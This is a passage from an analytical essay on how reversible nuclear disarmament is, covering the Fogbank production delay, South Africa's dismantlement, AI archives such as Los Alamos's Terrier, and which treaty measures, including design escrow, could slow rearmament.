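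NNSA recognised the risk and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. The plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

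Missing records were only part of the trouble. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* discusses a Los Alamos article that traced the problem to an impurity. The original makers had not known the impurity mattered, so even careful notes might have left it out.

In a reply printed in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe and said that the departure of experienced staff had only complicated building a new plant. The Center blamed bad management, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico thought the work had simply needed higher priority. GAO's findings support both lost knowledge and bad management as explanations, since NNSA wasted much of the time it had set aside to recover what it had lost.

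For a rich country with a working weapons complex, the loss was cheap to reverse. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the W76 programme's estimated cost in 2009, and production had succeeded by the spring of 2008. But a disarmed state would have no pilot line and would have to restart many processes at once. If it needed twenty, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a similar unexpected problem, the chance of at least one such problem would be 88 per cent.

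A state with better simulation software may not need to recover a lost skill if it can design a substitute material. In 2000 NNSA dropped the idea of replacing Fogbank because the laboratory's simulations were too crude to show that a different material would work as well. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for the agency to take up the idea again.

### South Africa

South Africa had six finished nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. Technicians melted down the uranium, and the government closed the plant that had enriched it. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Officials shredded about 12,000 technical documents before de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared production records with the remaining uranium and watched workers disable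 the test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

South Africa's government had removed the plant, the papers and the organisation together, so a successor would have had to replace all three. But the country kept roughly 220 kilograms of uranium, enough for about eight weapons by the IAEA's measure, and resisted American requests to give it up. The IAEA monitors the material, which makes secret use difficult, but a government willing to break openly with inspectors could rearm faster than one that had to obtain uranium first.

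Shredding the documents before inspectors arrived also meant that the inspectors could not check whether an engineer had taken a drawing home, although they could account for uranium by measuring it. In the 1980s most of the designs were on paper in a few secure offices, but a programme that ended today would have digital backups.

### What AI could preserve

Los Alamos is trying to prevent the kind of loss that delayed Fogbank. Its chatbot Terrier, which runs on a classified network, lets researchers search more than two million documents (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). These include records from the closed pit factory at Rocky Flats, and staff still use those records in planning production. The laboratory had calculated that cataloguing eight decades of documents by hand would take about 2,000 years. AI now rereads the scans, summarises them and extracts keywords. Staff have also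 recorded more than 100 videos of experienced colleagues, many close to retirement, explaining their work.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to go further and reduce the need for tacit knowledge itself. They think models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and manuals may be able to guide less experienced staff through weapons work. Montgomery, a sceptic they cite, argued in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is already so common that most states will have people who can use it. Neither side has tested its claim on a real programme.

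A former nuclear power would gain more from such tools than a newcomer, because it would have its own records to search. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought AI might automate parts of weapons research that have accumulated a lot of data, such as simulations and studies of ageing.

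Robots could preserve manual skill in a similar way. *Manufacturing the Mission* (Hutterer 2026) describes a robotic arm at Los Alamos that cleans impurities from the surface of a plutonium part inside a glovebox. Much of the skill that a technician would take into retirement is instead in a program that the laboratory can copy. A fully automated weapons plant would therefore turn much tacit knowledge into files, and its sensors would record details of the kind that the makers of Fogbank never wrote down.

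Weapons design still depends on people and experiments, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine that describes Terrier. A physicist there says that new staff in weapons design need five to ten years to become truly productive. A package of online learning materials for the team designing the W93, a new submarine warhead, saves each employee an estimated 55 hours of searching. One explosive experiment with a substitute for plutonium began in 2017 and took eight years. In September 2025 the laboratory used its proton beam to film moving plutonium for the first time since 2007, because it needs real measurements to check its simulations.

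A weapons code that a state stored in 2026 might also need rewriting to run on the computers of 2050. Los Alamos is rewriting its weapons codes because the newest supercomputers use different processors, and the work is far from finished. Rewriting is likely to get easier, since AI is already good at translating and repairing code.

These delays come from a laboratory that works at a peacetime pace and wants high confidence in new or ageing warheads. A government in a hurry could rebuild a design it had already tested and accept more doubt about how well it would work. South Africa is not known to have tested its bombs. AI therefore seems likely to slow the loss of weapons knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, at least in countries with good archives. It would help a state without fissile material much less.

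### What a treaty could control

The earlier formula for the time to rebuild a first weapon is *D* = max(*M*, *P*) + *A*, where *M* is the time to obtain material, *P* is preparation time and *A* is final assembly time. Deleting designs would lengthen only *P*. Suppose deletion raises *P* from 6 months to 18, and assembly takes one month. If the state kept its plutonium, *M* is close to zero, and deletion would delay the first weapon from month 7 to month 19. If AI helped engineers relearn the work in 9 months, the first weapon would arrive in month 10. But a state that had given up its plutonium and needed 36 months to make more would take 37 months in all three cases.

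| Measure | What it slows | What inspectors could confirm | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up fissile material | Obtaining material | Quantities, with some error | A hidden stock or new production |
| Dismantling plants | Making material and parts | Destruction of known plants | Secret plants or converted civilian workshops |
| Deleting designs and codes | Preparation | Only the copies they are shown | One hidden copy |
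| Restricting AI models | Preparation | Perhaps the rules on commercial services | Open models, or the state's own |

Eliminating weapons material has the best record of making disarmament hard to reverse. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, and American power stations used it as fuel. Nobody can turn the used fuel back into the original stock. Russia could enrich more uranium, but it would have to run large plants.

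Restricting AI models looks like a weaker safeguard. A treaty could require companies to block their models from helping with weapons, which would matter most for countries without an archive. But a former nuclear power could train its own model on secret files. Terrier answers questions by retrieving documents, so deleting the documents would disable much of it. A model trained on them would retain some of their content even after they were deleted, and inspectors would struggle to find out how much.

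The destruction of files is the hardest to verify because copying a file leaves the original intact. Removing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, and instruments can detect the metal's radiation, but copying a file leaves no such evidence. Inspectors who watched a government erase a drive would not know what had been on it. They could not open the files to check, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire the bomb.

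Small inspection errors also have different effects for plutonium and for designs. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of the American military plutonium stock, they would leave 384 kilograms, enough for about 48 weapons. That is dangerous, but it is a small fraction of the present arsenal. A single missed copy of a design, however, would preserve the whole design. If copies exist in 200 places and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

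A ban on keeping designs could therefore harm the states that obeyed it. In the example above, a state that secretly kept its files and some plutonium could build a weapon in 7 months, while an honest rival with plutonium would need 19. The violator would be the only state with a nuclear weapon for a year, plus the time its rivals took to notice and decide to build their own.

Escrow might reduce that danger. Each state could deposit an encrypted copy of its designs in a guarded store and destroy all other copies, with the key divided so that, for example, any three of five governments could together decrypt the files. If one state broke the treaty, the others could recover their designs and prepare in 6 months instead of 18. A cheat could still hide a copy, but it would gain much less. But escrow would also preserve the means of rearming, a condition Müller wanted abolition to end. The governments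 holding the key would have to agree quickly that a violation had occurred, and a false alarm could return the designs to every state during a crisis.
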